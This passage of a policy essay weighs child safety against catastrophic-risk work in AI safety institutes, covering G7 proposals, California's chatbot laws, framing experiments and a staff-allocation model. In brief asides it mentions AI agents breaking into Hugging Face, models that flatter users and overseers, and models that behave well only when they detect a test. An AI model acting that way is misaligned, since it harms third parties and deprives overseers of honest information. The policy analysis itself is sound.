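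A bad rating for one donor doesn't rule out quieter influence. Money could affect which products the institute tests first, how long it waits for a company's reply, or whether it takes up a subject that would embarrass every company. An outsider would have trouble detecting this. The size of the risk depends on how much each company gives, which Reed did not say. The institute could carry on without a donor that supplied $1 million of the $20 million, but losing one that supplied $8 million might mean redundancies, and the institute's director would have to consider that before publishing.

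There are better ways to fund testing. American motor insurers fund an institute that crash-tests cars, and they save money when cars get safer, so their interests roughly match drivers'. Governments could also require AI companies to pay into a common fund, as large online companies do for Ofcom, and let someone else decide how to spend it. Until then, there may be less testing without company money. Reed said it would be "great if government did this", but that the current administration is "not in the mood".

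### An international body

OpenAI suggested a different arrangement in June 2026, shortly before the G7 summit in Évian, France. Its paper *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* called for an institute dedicated to young people's safety. Under the proposal, governments could create a new international body, or give a new or existing national AI institute a global mandate to share research, evidence and guidance. OpenAI said that the institute could build on Common Sense's institute, and that what it did mattered more than how it was set up.

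A national institute such as Britain's could begin with existing staff and relationships, but its country's ministers would still control the budget, and taxpayers might question paying for research on chatbots in Brazil. A new international body would have a better claim to speak for other countries, but it would first need a treaty or agreement, a building, a director and money from several governments. Either could suit research on children in many languages, but under the proposal neither would have the power to see an unreleased model or demand a company's records.

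#### The company's interest in the standards

OpenAI set out nine principles for any agreement on young people's safety. Companies should estimate users' ages and apply stronger protections when unsure of someone's age, assess risks to young people every year, and offer parental controls. They should also have procedures for handling self-harm and grooming, design AI that doesn't replace real relationships, and not sell minors' personal information. The company also supports independent audits and government enforcement.

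OpenAI says its products already reflect these principles, which is part of the difficulty. If a company persuades governments to adopt its existing practices as the standard, it has little to change, while its smaller rivals may have to buy age-estimation systems and hire compliance staff. It can also steer attention towards faults it has already fixed. OpenAI asks that risk assessments weigh benefits to young people as well as harms, which is reasonable but gives a company more room to justify a product.

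The details matter more than the headings. An annual risk assessment may be less strict than it sounds, because a chatbot update that encouraged self-harm in February might do its damage long before the next assessment. The proposed institute would also have to answer questions such as whether OpenAI's age prediction, which can take a fortnight, meets the principle on age. It should answer them without OpenAI taking part.

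There are decent replies on OpenAI's behalf. Developers know things about their products that no one else does, so an institute that refused to listen to them would write worse standards. The principles would also bind OpenAI, and independent audits could produce findings it disliked. And an AI company's interest in an international institute doesn't make the institute a bad idea.

Those replies justify hearing OpenAI's evidence and taking the proposal seriously, but not giving the company a vote on the standards. OpenAI proposed the body, offered its principles, and named as a model an institute that its own foundation helps to fund. This combination of roles deserves more suspicion than any one of them. Governments could keep the idea but separate the roles by requiring companies to submit data, publishing every company's comments on draft standards, and barring people who have recently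 worked for a developer from the final decision.

### What governments did with the idea

On 16 June, AFP's *Campaigners urge G7 chiefs to protect children from AI risks* (2026) reported that campaigners had appealed to the G7 leaders to protect children from AI. The next day the leaders issued a joint text, *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026), but did not create an institute. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea supported the text.

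The call covers social media as well as AI. On chatbots, the G7 leaders recognised risks to children's wellbeing and asked companies to provide protective default settings, parental controls and age checks. They called the ban on AI-made CSAM and online grooming "non-negotiable". In the passage closest to OpenAI's proposal, they supported "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing how AI models affect minors' safety. But they named nobody to carry out the evaluations and promised no money for them. They did ask their ministers to meet regularly and assess progress by the end of 2026.

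G7 digital ministers agreed principles on protecting children online on 29 May, according to Digital Watch's *G7 agrees on the first common principles on protecting children online*. At the same meeting, they agreed to keep working towards a shared understanding of how to assess AI risks, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological capabilities. At the June summit, leaders promised closer ties on AI and discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

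#### Two subjects, two tables

When the ministers met again online on 20 October, they discussed AI security and the protection of minors as separate items. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) gives the fullest account, drawing on documents from Japan's communications ministry.

In a written statement on AI security, the French chair listed cyberattacks, unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control, and misuse for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Ministers discussed what developers could do at every stage, including before release. The chair's statement also raised the option of a dedicated high-level group to coordinate governments' responses, and suggested using the work of existing bodies, including the international network of AI safety institutes.

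France proposed an international platform for scientific cooperation on the risks young people face online, and countries are to discuss how to launch it. The five countries that had supported the leaders' call joined only the item on minors. According to 春夏冬, the chair's statement covered only AI security.

The written statement is some evidence that ministers took catastrophic risk more seriously than harms to minors. But the leaders had issued a call on minors in June, and the October talks on minors included five extra countries, which together have more than twice the population of the G7 countries. The security talks may also have been smaller because governments don't like to discuss weapons with a larger group.

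The split still affects where a child-safety function could sit. The G7 suggested AI safety institutes as a resource for security, while a scientific platform would organise research on young people. Such a platform would suit long studies of attachment and learning in several countries, but not checks on whether a model released next month can make CSAM. No one at the October meeting appears to have proposed a body to run such checks for the G7 as a whole.

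#### Canada's board

Canada wants a new body to evaluate AI models before release. In September its AI minister, Evan Solomon, told G7 counterparts about a "technology stability board" that would do this, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney had said a few days earlier that something like the Financial Stability Board would make sense.

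The Financial Stability Board, which governments founded in 2009 after the financial crisis, brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators. It can't fine a bank, but its members agree on standards, put them into their own laws and review one another's progress. Its example suggests that an international body can last for many years without legal powers if its members have them at home.

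It also shows that Canada would still have to settle how to get the engineers and company consent needed to test unreleased models, since a committee of officials comes with neither. The October statement leaned towards using existing bodies rather than building new ones, which doesn't help Canada's plan, but Solomon has not dropped it. On 3 December he said that something had to be set up very quickly because AI safety and cybersecurity were urgent (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

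Solomon has publicly argued for the board on grounds of AI safety and cybersecurity in general, and he has not presented it as a body for children. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has not presented his plan as one for children either. In November he asked countries to agree by next year on a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. The danger he singles out in The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) is autonomous weapons. Either plan could include children's safety if governments wrote it in. An international body for children could also grow out of the network where Ofcom, the eSafety Commissioner and other online safety regulators already meet.

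### Choosing a home

| | Access | Power to compel | Expertise on children | Independence from companies | Staying power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit in an AI safety institute | Best before release, but by consent | None | Would have to hire or borrow it | Public money, but relies on goodwill | Weak unless ministers write it into the remit |
| Regulator | Products on sale, and company records | Strong, for products the law covers | Good on online harms; varies on AI | Strong | Strong, because statute protects it |
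| Non-profit | Ordinary user accounts | None | Strong | Depends on donors | Depends on donors |
| International body | None of its own as proposed | None as proposed | Could pool it from many countries | Depends on who pays and votes | Potentially good, but slow to start |

Of the four options, a regulator is the best place for child-safety work on chatbots. It does well on power, independence and durability, which are hard to add to a body that lacks them, and a government can fix the regulator's main weakness by hiring technical staff. An AI safety institute is still the better place to test unreleased models for CSAM. A country that split the work this way would have two small teams instead of one large one, and they would need to work together.

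Sharing information is the obvious way for an institute and a regulator to work together, but it could discourage developers from cooperating with the institute. If a developer voluntarily shows the UK institute an unreleased model, and the institute passes what it learns to a regulator that can fine the developer, the developer will show the institute less next time. The House Science Committee's bill on CAISI would avoid this problem, but only by barring regulators from using such information.

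Lending staff to Ofcom would be safer than sharing files with it. An engineer from the institute could spend six months there designing tests in which models hold long conversations with simulated teenagers, and Ofcom could then use its own powers to make companies run them. Whatever the engineer had learned about unreleased models would stay confidential. This separation would be imperfect, because an engineer who has seen a company's weaknesses will probably design sharper tests for them. But Ofcom would gain some of the skill it lacks without the institute passing it information about companies.

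This would be harder in the United States, where the AI safety institute has published no work on children and the consumer regulator can demand records but has no general duty to keep children safe online. Until Congress changes one of these bodies, a non-profit that tests products through ordinary accounts will do much of the public child-safety testing of American chatbots, partly with the companies' money.

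## Whether attention to one risk weakens or helps work on the other

Campaigners for child safety and people worried about catastrophic risk often need support from the same legislators, and in Britain they want time from the same institute. One view, the distraction claim, is that concern about one risk draws attention away from the other. The opposing view, the support claim, is that pressure to protect children produces tools, such as audits and incident reports, that also reduce catastrophic risk. Either claim could be true of what newspaper readers pay attention to but false of how an institute spends its budget.

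### Do warnings of catastrophe make people care less about present harms?

Critics who call catastrophic risk a distraction usually mean that talk of human extinction leads people to neglect harms that are already happening. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The experiments had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

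Each experiment had four groups. Three each read five headlines with short introductory texts that presented AI in one of three ways: as an existential threat, as a cause of immediate harm, or as beneficial. The control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would differ only in what they read about.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, the researchers asked whether AI was capable of causing each outcome. They came to suspect that people were mixing up likelihood and impact in their answers, so in the second study they asked separately how likely the outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. In the third study, they asked all three questions.

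| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | <0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
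| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Testing that many at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce three or four false positives even if the headlines had no effect, and the adjusted p-values correct for this. The clearest effect of the existential-risk headlines was to make people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. Concern about immediate harms mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. In the third study, all four groups considered immediate risks more likely than existential ones.

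In one contrary result, from the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the adjusted p-value narrowly missed the threshold. The third study did not reproduce the fall. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies that the true effect was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, so a fall of 0.42 among Americans looks unlikely. The third study had no British participants, so it can't rule out an effect in Britain.

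Reading five headlines once is also very different from reading about extinction for years. The present harms that worried participants most were ones like bias, misinformation and job losses, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about child safety. The article tests only whether reading about extinction distracts people from present harms. An institute's directors might worry more that stories about suicidal teenagers make people care less about pandemics.

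### From readers to budgets

Some readers have drawn a stronger conclusion than the result supports. The essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes from it that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of present ones.

People can become more worried about weapons without becoming less worried about children, but an institute's budget is fixed. Even if every minister and official reacted as the participants in the experiments did, and cared about both subjects, they would still have to decide which of two vacant posts to fill. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as an answer to questions about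 funding, expertise or what regulators attend to.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looked beyond individuals to policy and public debate. It found the distraction claim largely unsupported, because attention to immediate harms had not fallen and had sometimes grown alongside discussion of existential risk. That is some evidence against the claim, but both could have grown because people were talking more about AI. If articles on a harm rise from 100 to 200 while all articles on AI rise from 500 to 2,000, the harm's share falls from 20 to 10 per cent. Nobody knows how much attention immediate harms would have received without the discussion of existential risk.

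Governments' actions are better evidence, but they point in different directions. When British ministers shifted their institute's focus towards security in February 2025, they dropped bias from its work but added child sexual abuse material. In California's 2025 session, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law on the most advanced models (SB 53) and a law on companion chatbots (SB 243) (California Governor's Office, 2025). So a legislature can deal with both subjects in one year. Passing two laws is easier than running two research programmes with one small staff, because companies do most of the work a law requires.

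### California's AB 1064

Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* presents the case that attention to child safety could help work on catastrophic risk. Danny Weiss, chief advocacy officer of Common Sense Media, told the publication that AI products should be tested before children use them, as car seats are. He thinks the same kind of testing, applied broadly, could help against weapons misuse and loss of control. He also credits concern about children with bringing safety into an American debate that had been about beating China.

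Weiss's organisation sponsored a Californian bill, AB 1064, that would have created such a system. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, includes the April 2025 text as *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025). A nine-member state board would have written the rules, including standards for auditors' independence. Developers of AI products that children were likely to use would have had to register them publicly, assess their risks and, from July 2028, submit them to independent audits.

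The audits were soon dropped from the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025) describes only prohibitions in its summary of the 23 May version. The final bill, reproduced in AGORA's *CA AB 1064* (2025), had neither audits nor a board. It prohibited offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm or putting flattery before the child's safety.

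Supporters of California's AB 1064 said its author had narrowed the bill in response to the state's financial difficulties. According to the Legislature's official analysis, *AB 1064* (2025), the Senate also removed provisions that opponents disliked. Newsom vetoed the narrowed bill in October 2025, arguing that its restrictions were so broad that they might amount to a total ban on minors' use of the products it covered.

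The bill had therefore lost its testing requirement but kept its prohibitions, and those prohibitions led to the veto. Testing requirements are more likely to be dropped in this way when money is short, because a state can write a ban cheaply but has to pay a board's staff. Dropping them also weakens the claim that work on one risk helps work on the other, since a ban on AI flirting with teenagers does not reduce the risk from pathogens.

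The ballot measure that Common Sense Media and OpenAI jointly backed in January 2026 again proposed audits. It would have required companies to send independent audits to California's attorney general, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026). The compromise dropped the right to sue that Common Sense Media had originally wanted. Other child-safety and civil society groups objected to the measure and to bypassing the legislature, and the sponsors halted it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026).

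Legislators then built on the measure's framework in SB 1119, which they named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose family has sued OpenAI over his suicide. *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, lists the law's main requirements and gives the votes as 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, with OpenAI's support (Lecher 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

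| | AB 1064, April 2025 | AB 1064, September 2025 | SB 1119, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | AI systems likely to be used by or on children | Companion chatbots | Companion chatbots |
| Independent audits | Yes | None | Yes |
| Assessment before release | For high-risk products | None | For new or substantially modified chatbots |
| Incident reports | To a state board and on the company's website | None | Through a system the attorney general oversees |
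| Families' right to sue | Yes | Yes | Yes, for some violations |
| Result | Legislators narrowed it | Governor vetoed it | Became law |

California hasn't had any audits yet. The June 2026 version of SB 1119 gave the attorney general until January 2028 to write the audit rules, with the first audits about six months later. If the final law kept that timetable, audits will start in mid-2028, when AB 1064 would originally have required them.

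### What carries over, tool by tool

#### Audits

An audit law trains auditors in how AI companies keep records and sets rules that let them see those records without leaking trade secrets. The auditors who check whether a developer assessed risks to children could also check whether it tested its models for weapons risks.

They couldn't judge the weapons tests themselves without different expertise and perhaps security clearance. The law also gives them no reason to look, because the risk assessments in the June version of SB 1119 concern harm to a chatbot's users, so the victims of a pathogen that a user made would not count. The duty to assess a chatbot before release also does not cover models that developers use only internally, where the UK institute sees the danger of AI improving itself. Audit reports go to the attorney general in confidence. The attorney general may share them with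 government agencies for enforcement and with researchers, but nothing guarantees that an AI safety institute would receive them.

#### Transparency duties

SB 1119 requires companies to publish a child safety policy. SB 53 similarly requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. In both cases, outsiders can compare what a company has promised with its behaviour.

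The two documents share little content, and details of how a weapons safeguard fails need more secrecy than details of a chatbot's faults.

Information about how models are trained would help work on both risks. The Assembly committee's analysis traces chatbots' flattery to the way developers adjust models using human feedback. Researchers who study teenagers want to know what that feedback rewards. So do researchers who study loss of control, because a model that has learned to please its users may also tell its overseers what they want to hear.

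#### Incident reporting

Any reporting system needs staff who can sort serious cases from trivial ones, and companies that keep proper logs. It also needs a way for outsiders to report, which both the first version of AB 1064 and SB 1119 included. Outside reports matter for catastrophic risk too, since OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face from the victim.

AB 1064's definition of an incident is poorly suited to catastrophic risk. It counted only an actual adverse impact on a child, so the break-ins of July 2026 would not have qualified, and neither would most near misses, which are the main source of evidence about catastrophes. Developers would have had 30 days to report, which may be reasonable for a pattern of bad advice but is far too slow for an agent loose on the internet.

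California also sends companies' reports to different offices. Under SB 243, companies will report on their suicide protocols to the Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027. SB 1119's incident system belongs to the attorney general, and serious incidents under SB 53 go to the Office of Emergency Services. If an update made a model sycophantic, the results might reach one office as a self-harm case and another as a security failure, without anyone connecting them.

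#### Safeguard testing

Automated tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, like those the UK institute's crime team built, carry over best between the two kinds of risk. They could work for both child sexual abuse material and weapons, and a weakness that lets someone past one safeguard often lets them past others. Testing long conversations is also useful for both, since safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on and a patient attacker can exploit that.

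But testers have to score the answers differently. A refusal is a success in a weapons test, while a bare refusal may be a failure when a teenager talks about suicide, because the teenager needs to hear where to get help. Child specialists would have to write much of the scoring guide.

#### Protection of open-weight models

Developers who want to keep offenders from adapting an open-weight model to make CSAM need safeguards that survive further training by somebody else. Developers worried about weapons need much the same thing. Progress on such safeguards would help with both risks, and so would platforms that check who is downloading a risky model.

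Filtering training data is more specific to each danger. Removing sexual images from an image generator's training data doesn't make a protein model safer, and the UK institute's test of filtering on protein models is little evidence of how well filtering works on image generators. The method of finding and removing dangerous data may carry over, but developers have to filter again for each danger.

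#### Age checks

Age checks do nothing against weapons misuse, because an adult attacker passes them. California's version doesn't help identify attackers either, because it relies on a signal designed to protect privacy, which gives the chatbot only the user's age bracket. Parental alerts and limits on daily use are also irrelevant to catastrophic risk.

Weiss calls age assurance "the linchpin" of most regulation for children. He has a point, since a company can't give a 13-year-old special protection without some idea of the user's age. So even a child-safety law written by people sympathetic to the support claim will contain large parts that help only children.

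### One framework or many narrow rules

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2024, told Transformer that he was glad policymakers were taking child safety seriously but worried about "a patchwork of different laws". *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbots by August. One Illinois bill would require an audit every two years with a public summary, while a California proposal would require a confidential one every year. A developer could pay for several audits of its chatbot without anyone checking its safeguards against weapons misuse.

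Brundage would prefer federal requirements for transparency and audits of leading companies' safety practices, with risks to children included in that framework. This would make the shared tools easier to build, but risks to children could become a minor part of the framework. The European code of practice, which is something like a single framework, makes it compulsory to assess cyber offence but not CSAM. To avoid the same omission, a federal law would need to name risks to children in its compulsory provisions.

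Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, favours safety by design, which means making products safe rather than only punishing harm afterwards. She points out that adults are also vulnerable to flattery and manipulation, and there is good evidence for this. The Assembly committee cites a Stanford study in which AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 per cent more often than people's answers did. The legislature's analysis of AB 1064 describes a test in which a chatbot urged a fictional man recovering from addiction to take drugs to get through a week at work. An age check would not protect an adult like him. Child-safety work that makes the product safer can therefore protect adults too, but a chatbot that doesn't flatter its users might still help someone build a weapon.

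#### Leicht against narrow solutions

Leicht argues in *AI & Child Safety* that narrow fixes such as age gates and children's modes will fail, for three reasons. Children will lie about their age or move to worse services. Companies will use the rules to shift blame, saying that the system worked and the child or the parents broke it. And once legislators have passed something, they will no longer face the political pressure that might have produced broader rules on advanced AI.

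The point about blame is persuasive and supports giving families a right to sue, as SB 1119 does for some violations. The claim that age limits "really work nowhere" goes too far. Leicht's evidence includes a surge in British downloads of VPNs, which disguise a user's location, after the Online Safety Act's age checks began. The surge shows that some people got round the checks, but it doesn't show how many children the checks still kept out.

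California is a partial test of the claim about political pressure. Passing a narrow chatbot law in 2025 did not end legislators' interest, since they passed a stronger one with audits the next year. But the second law still covers only companion chatbots, so pressure over children led to more rules about children, roughly as Leicht feared.

Leicht leans towards having the state set safety goals and license private regulators to enforce them, though he doesn't propose a finished alternative. He also warns against measures of success that companies can easily meet without solving the problem. If a regulator judged chatbots by how often they named a crisis hotline, a developer could add the number to every reply. People who test models for weapons risks have the same difficulty with models that behave well only when they detect a test.

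#### Ball's case for a simple law

Dean Ball takes almost the opposite view in *On AI and Children* (2026), which the Foundation for American Innovation published and Hyperdimensional carries in full. Ball would require large companies to detect or verify users' ages, restrict content for minors and offer parental controls, which are the narrow fixes that Leicht rejects. Ball argues that lawsuits over teenagers' deaths have already pushed OpenAI in this direction, and that a law would bind the companies that ignore such pressure.

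Ball also expects child-safety laws to drive some children to open-weight models on foreign websites, where parents can see nothing. Even then, a law could reduce harm overall. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 young users come to harm on ordinary chatbots, and that a law halves this rate but drives 100 of the 1,000 to foreign websites. The 900 who remain would suffer 4.5 cases of harm. Total harm would still fall unless the other 100 suffered more than 5.5 cases, which is 5.5 times their original rate.

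Safeguards on popular AI products protect most children, because most children use whatever is convenient. They are less effective against a determined attacker seeking help with a weapon, who will look for the least protected model that is capable enough. Child-safety rules can therefore succeed while open-weight models remain unprotected, and that success would be little evidence of lower catastrophic risk.

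Ball thinks coding agents may soon let a teenager break into a school's network or a classmate's smart home devices, and complained in January that no children's safety advocate was discussing this. The child is the possible attacker in this case, and a safeguard that stopped a 15-year-old from hacking a school might also stop an adult from hacking a hospital. The UK institute's cyber tests are already relevant to this kind of child safety, even though nobody designed them for it.

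### Which work overlaps and which competes

Work on child safety overlaps most with work on catastrophic risk when it concerns the model itself. Institutes can use methods from testing safeguards against CSAM, making open-weight models harder to adapt, and studying manipulation over long conversations to address catastrophic risk too. Age checks and alerts to parents concern user accounts rather than the model, and they have almost no use against catastrophic risk. Audits, transparency duties and incident reports could serve both subjects, but only if legislators define harm more broadly than SB 1119 does.

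The child-safety work that shares the most tools with catastrophic-risk work also competes with it for staff, because it needs the engineers an institute wants for cyber tests. Some of their effort produces software and methods that catastrophic-risk testers can reuse. If the same engineers checked whether parental alerts arrive, they would produce almost nothing those testers could use. Long studies of attachment are also of little use to weapons testers, but they take less engineering time because they mainly need psychologists.

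## Dividing a fixed budget between the two

Economists' rule for dividing a fixed number of staff between two subjects is to equalise marginal value. An institute's directors should move staff to the subject that would gain more from one more person, until an extra person would do equal good in either.

Marginal value is the good done by one more unit of staff or money. The next recruit might do more good on child safety even if an institute's work on catastrophic risk does far more good in total.

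### An illustrative example

Suppose an institute has 100 staff, with *x* on catastrophic risk and *y* on child safety, and the good they do is 3√*x* + √*y*. These numbers are invented. The square roots mean that each new person adds less than the last, so a team has to quadruple in size to double its output. The 3 means that a catastrophic-risk team does three times as much good as a child-safety team of the same size.

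One more person adds about 3/(2√*x*) on catastrophic risk and about 1/(2√*y*) on child safety. The two are equal when *x* is nine times *y*, so the best split is 90 on catastrophic risk and 10 on child safety.

| Staff on catastrophic risk | Staff on child safety | Good done |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 30.0 |
| 99 | 1 | 30.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 64 | 36 | 30.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 28.3 |
| 0 | 100 | 10.0 |

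The best split is only about 5 per cent better than full concentration, and an equal split is worse than having no child-safety team. Half of the gain comes from the first person, but this results from using square roots, which rise most steeply near zero. A lone child psychologist with no engineers would probably achieve much less than the formula predicts.

A second team also needs its own managers, partners and procedures. If this overhead takes *c* staff, the most good the rest can do is √(10 × (100 − *c*)). When *c* is 10, this falls to 30, the same as if all 100 staff worked on catastrophic risk. If the overhead of a child-safety team takes more than 10 staff, the institute should concentrate on catastrophic risk.

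The answer also depends on who else does the work. If a regulator has 12 equivalent staff on the same child-safety work, the second term becomes √(12 + *y*). The institute's first child-safety recruit would then add about 0.144, while the hundredth person on catastrophic risk adds about 0.150, so the institute should assign no one to child safety. If the regulator had five such staff, the institute should assign five or six of its own.

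Staff elsewhere count as equivalent only if they do the same kind of work, so Ofcom employees who deal with illegal posts don't count towards the 12 if the work in question is testing unreleased models. The same adjustment applies to catastrophic risk. If companies and other institutes were already doing the work of 100 equivalent staff on it, and nobody else worked on child safety, the best split would be 80 and 20.

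### What goes into the weights

The best split depends mostly on the weight, which is 3 in the formula. It would be 50/50 with a weight of 1, 80/20 with a weight of 2, and 99/1 with a weight of 10.

People who set priorities this way usually consider a problem's scale, its neglectedness and its tractability, which is the share of the harm that a given amount of work can prevent. The weight is scale multiplied by tractability, so a weight of 3 could describe a harm that is 300 times as large but only a hundredth as tractable. The number of staff working on the problem elsewhere accounts for neglectedness. An institute can easily count neglectedness twice if it gives a risk a higher weight because few people work on it and then also subtracts the people who do.

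The choice of weight therefore depends on two disputed facts: how likely a catastrophe is and how much testing could do about it. It also depends on disputed moral judgments about how many cases of sexual abuse are as bad as one death, and whether people who haven't been born yet count as much as children alive now. Two directors who agreed on every fact could still choose weights as different as 1 and 10.

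### Objections to the calculation

One objection is that if nobody can agree on the weights, the formula only makes its user's existing beliefs look more precise than they are. This is largely right about the exact answer, but the directors may not need one, because some splits do fairly well under very different weights. If they choose 90 and 10, they lose about 2 per cent of the good they could have done if the true weight is 10, and about 11 per cent if it is 1. Full concentration would lose 29 per cent in the second case. People who disagree about the weights might therefore still agree on a small child-safety team, provided its overhead is low.

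Another objection is that a duty to a particular child shouldn't be traded against the expected total of harm prevented. Suppose a tester examining a chatbot's hacking ability finds records of it coaching a real 14-year-old to self-harm. Reporting this properly would take two days, and spending those days on weapons tests might prevent more deaths on average. Almost everyone would say the tester must report it.

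The objection seems correct, but it doesn't settle how many people to hire. Most of an institute's child-safety work would protect future users of a model that isn't on sale yet. Nobody can identify those children now, or the children who would die in an engineered pandemic. The objection supports a firm rule that staff act on any danger they find to a real child, and following that rule would take up little of the budget.

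A third group of critics would say that a state owes some work to its citizens whatever its marginal value. Governments keep courts open for burglary cases even if hospitals would save more lives with the money. Protecting children from sexual abuse is plausibly such a duty. But the duty falls on the government as a whole, so an institute can leave the work to a regulator or the police if they are actually doing it. If ministers authorised only the institute to test unreleased models for CSAM, the institute would have to do that testing even if another weapons test looked more valuable.

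### Guaranteed minimum shares

A government that accepts some of these objections could guarantee each subject a minimum share of the budget and divide only the remainder by marginal value. In the example, a minimum of 10 child-safety staff changes nothing, because the best split already has 10. If the regulator has 12 equivalent staff, the institute would otherwise add none, and the minimum lowers the total from 33.5 to 33.2, or about 1 per cent. A small minimum therefore sacrifices little, and it limits the damage if the government has badly underestimated a subject.

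Minimums take up a large share of a budget when there are many of them. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes grants for police, fire and ambulance services that guaranteed every state at least 0.75 per cent of the money. Together these guarantees took up 40 per cent of the money, leaving much less for the places at most risk. If the UK institute guaranteed each of its six risk areas at least 10 per cent of its budget, it would commit 60 per cent before comparing any projects.

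Organisations can also meet a minimum without doing the work it was meant to secure. *A Failure of Initiative*, a 2006 report by a committee of the US House of Representatives, describes how local officials coped with grants that they could spend only on preparing for terrorism. The weapon of mass destruction in an exercise might be "little more than pretext" for testing an evacuation plan. This did no harm in Alabama, where officials needed to practise evacuations anyway. But an AI safety institute could avoid the work by counting a few questions about children in a general test of safeguards as its child-safety programme. Ministers would do better to guarantee particular work, such as a five-year study of companion chatbots, and to make the institute publish what it spent.

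### Why organisations drift from the plan

Even if the directors chose the best split, the institute might not keep to it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains one reason, using a theory of an employer who gives a worker several tasks and can measure some of them better than others.

In the simplest version, a worker has two tasks and receives a fixed sum plus a bonus for each task based on measured performance. Random error in the measures makes the bonuses risky, and workers dislike risk, so the employer offers only a small bonus for a task that is hard to measure. But the worker has limited attention, so a large bonus for the easily measured task draws effort away from the other one. If both tasks matter, the best contract can be a fixed wage with no bonuses, even if the employer can measure one of the tasks perfectly.

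Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. One remedy is to divide the jobs, so that one person does the easily measured tasks and someone else does the rest. This supports giving long-term research on harms to children to separate staff, who would not have to compete with colleagues producing a new test result every week.

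Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applies the theory to American federal agencies, whose "employer" is mainly Congress. Biber predicts that an agency will underperform on a goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with one that is easier to measure. For example, critics have accused the US Forest Service of putting timber before the environment. An agency can underperform in this way even if its staff want exactly what Congress wants and no industry has influenced them. The problem is smaller when goals are complements, meaning that work on one makes the other easier, and larger when they are substitutes. Tests of safeguards against CSAM and against weapons misuse are partly complements, while a weapons test and a study of attachment are closer to substitutes.

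The theory fits public bodies less well than firms. The UK institute caps its specialists' pay and can't offer them large bonuses for passing a target. But ministers can reward an institute with money, new duties and attention, and Biber argues that such incentives can also distort an agency's work.

Biber's remedies all have drawbacks. Congress can make the decisions itself, but it delegated them to save time. It can split an agency, which is often impractical, or order it to develop better measures, which its staff may resist. Another agency can be allowed to comment on the decisions or to block them, and blocking works better but leads to more disputes and lawsuits. For AI safety institutes, commenting would take little effort to arrange. Ofcom could publish a short opinion each year on whether the UK institute's plan neglects children, and the directors would have to answer it or appear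 unable to.

#### Which subject would lose?

The theory doesn't predict that either subject as a whole will be neglected, because both include work that is easy to measure. Testers can measure hacking ability and refusals to help with abuse imagery, but not damage to children's attachment or what a model hides during a test. Left alone, an institute might run plenty of cyber and refusal tests and neglect the harder research on both children and loss of control.

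Political pressure could lead an institute to cut its staff on catastrophic risk. If a year passes without an AI catastrophe while newspapers report several cases of chatbots harming children, ministers might ask why so many people are working on a danger that hasn't materialized.

Which team loses engineers in a crisis depends on what has gone wrong. If an AI-assisted attack shut down hospitals, the directors would probably borrow engineers from the child-safety team. They might borrow from the biology team if a chatbot update led to a cluster of teenage suicides. Over a series of crises, child safety seems more likely to lose engineers, because harm in private conversations takes longer to come to light. Borrowed staff may also not come back, since a crisis tends to leave behind new laws, budgets and job titles.

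#### Too many subjects

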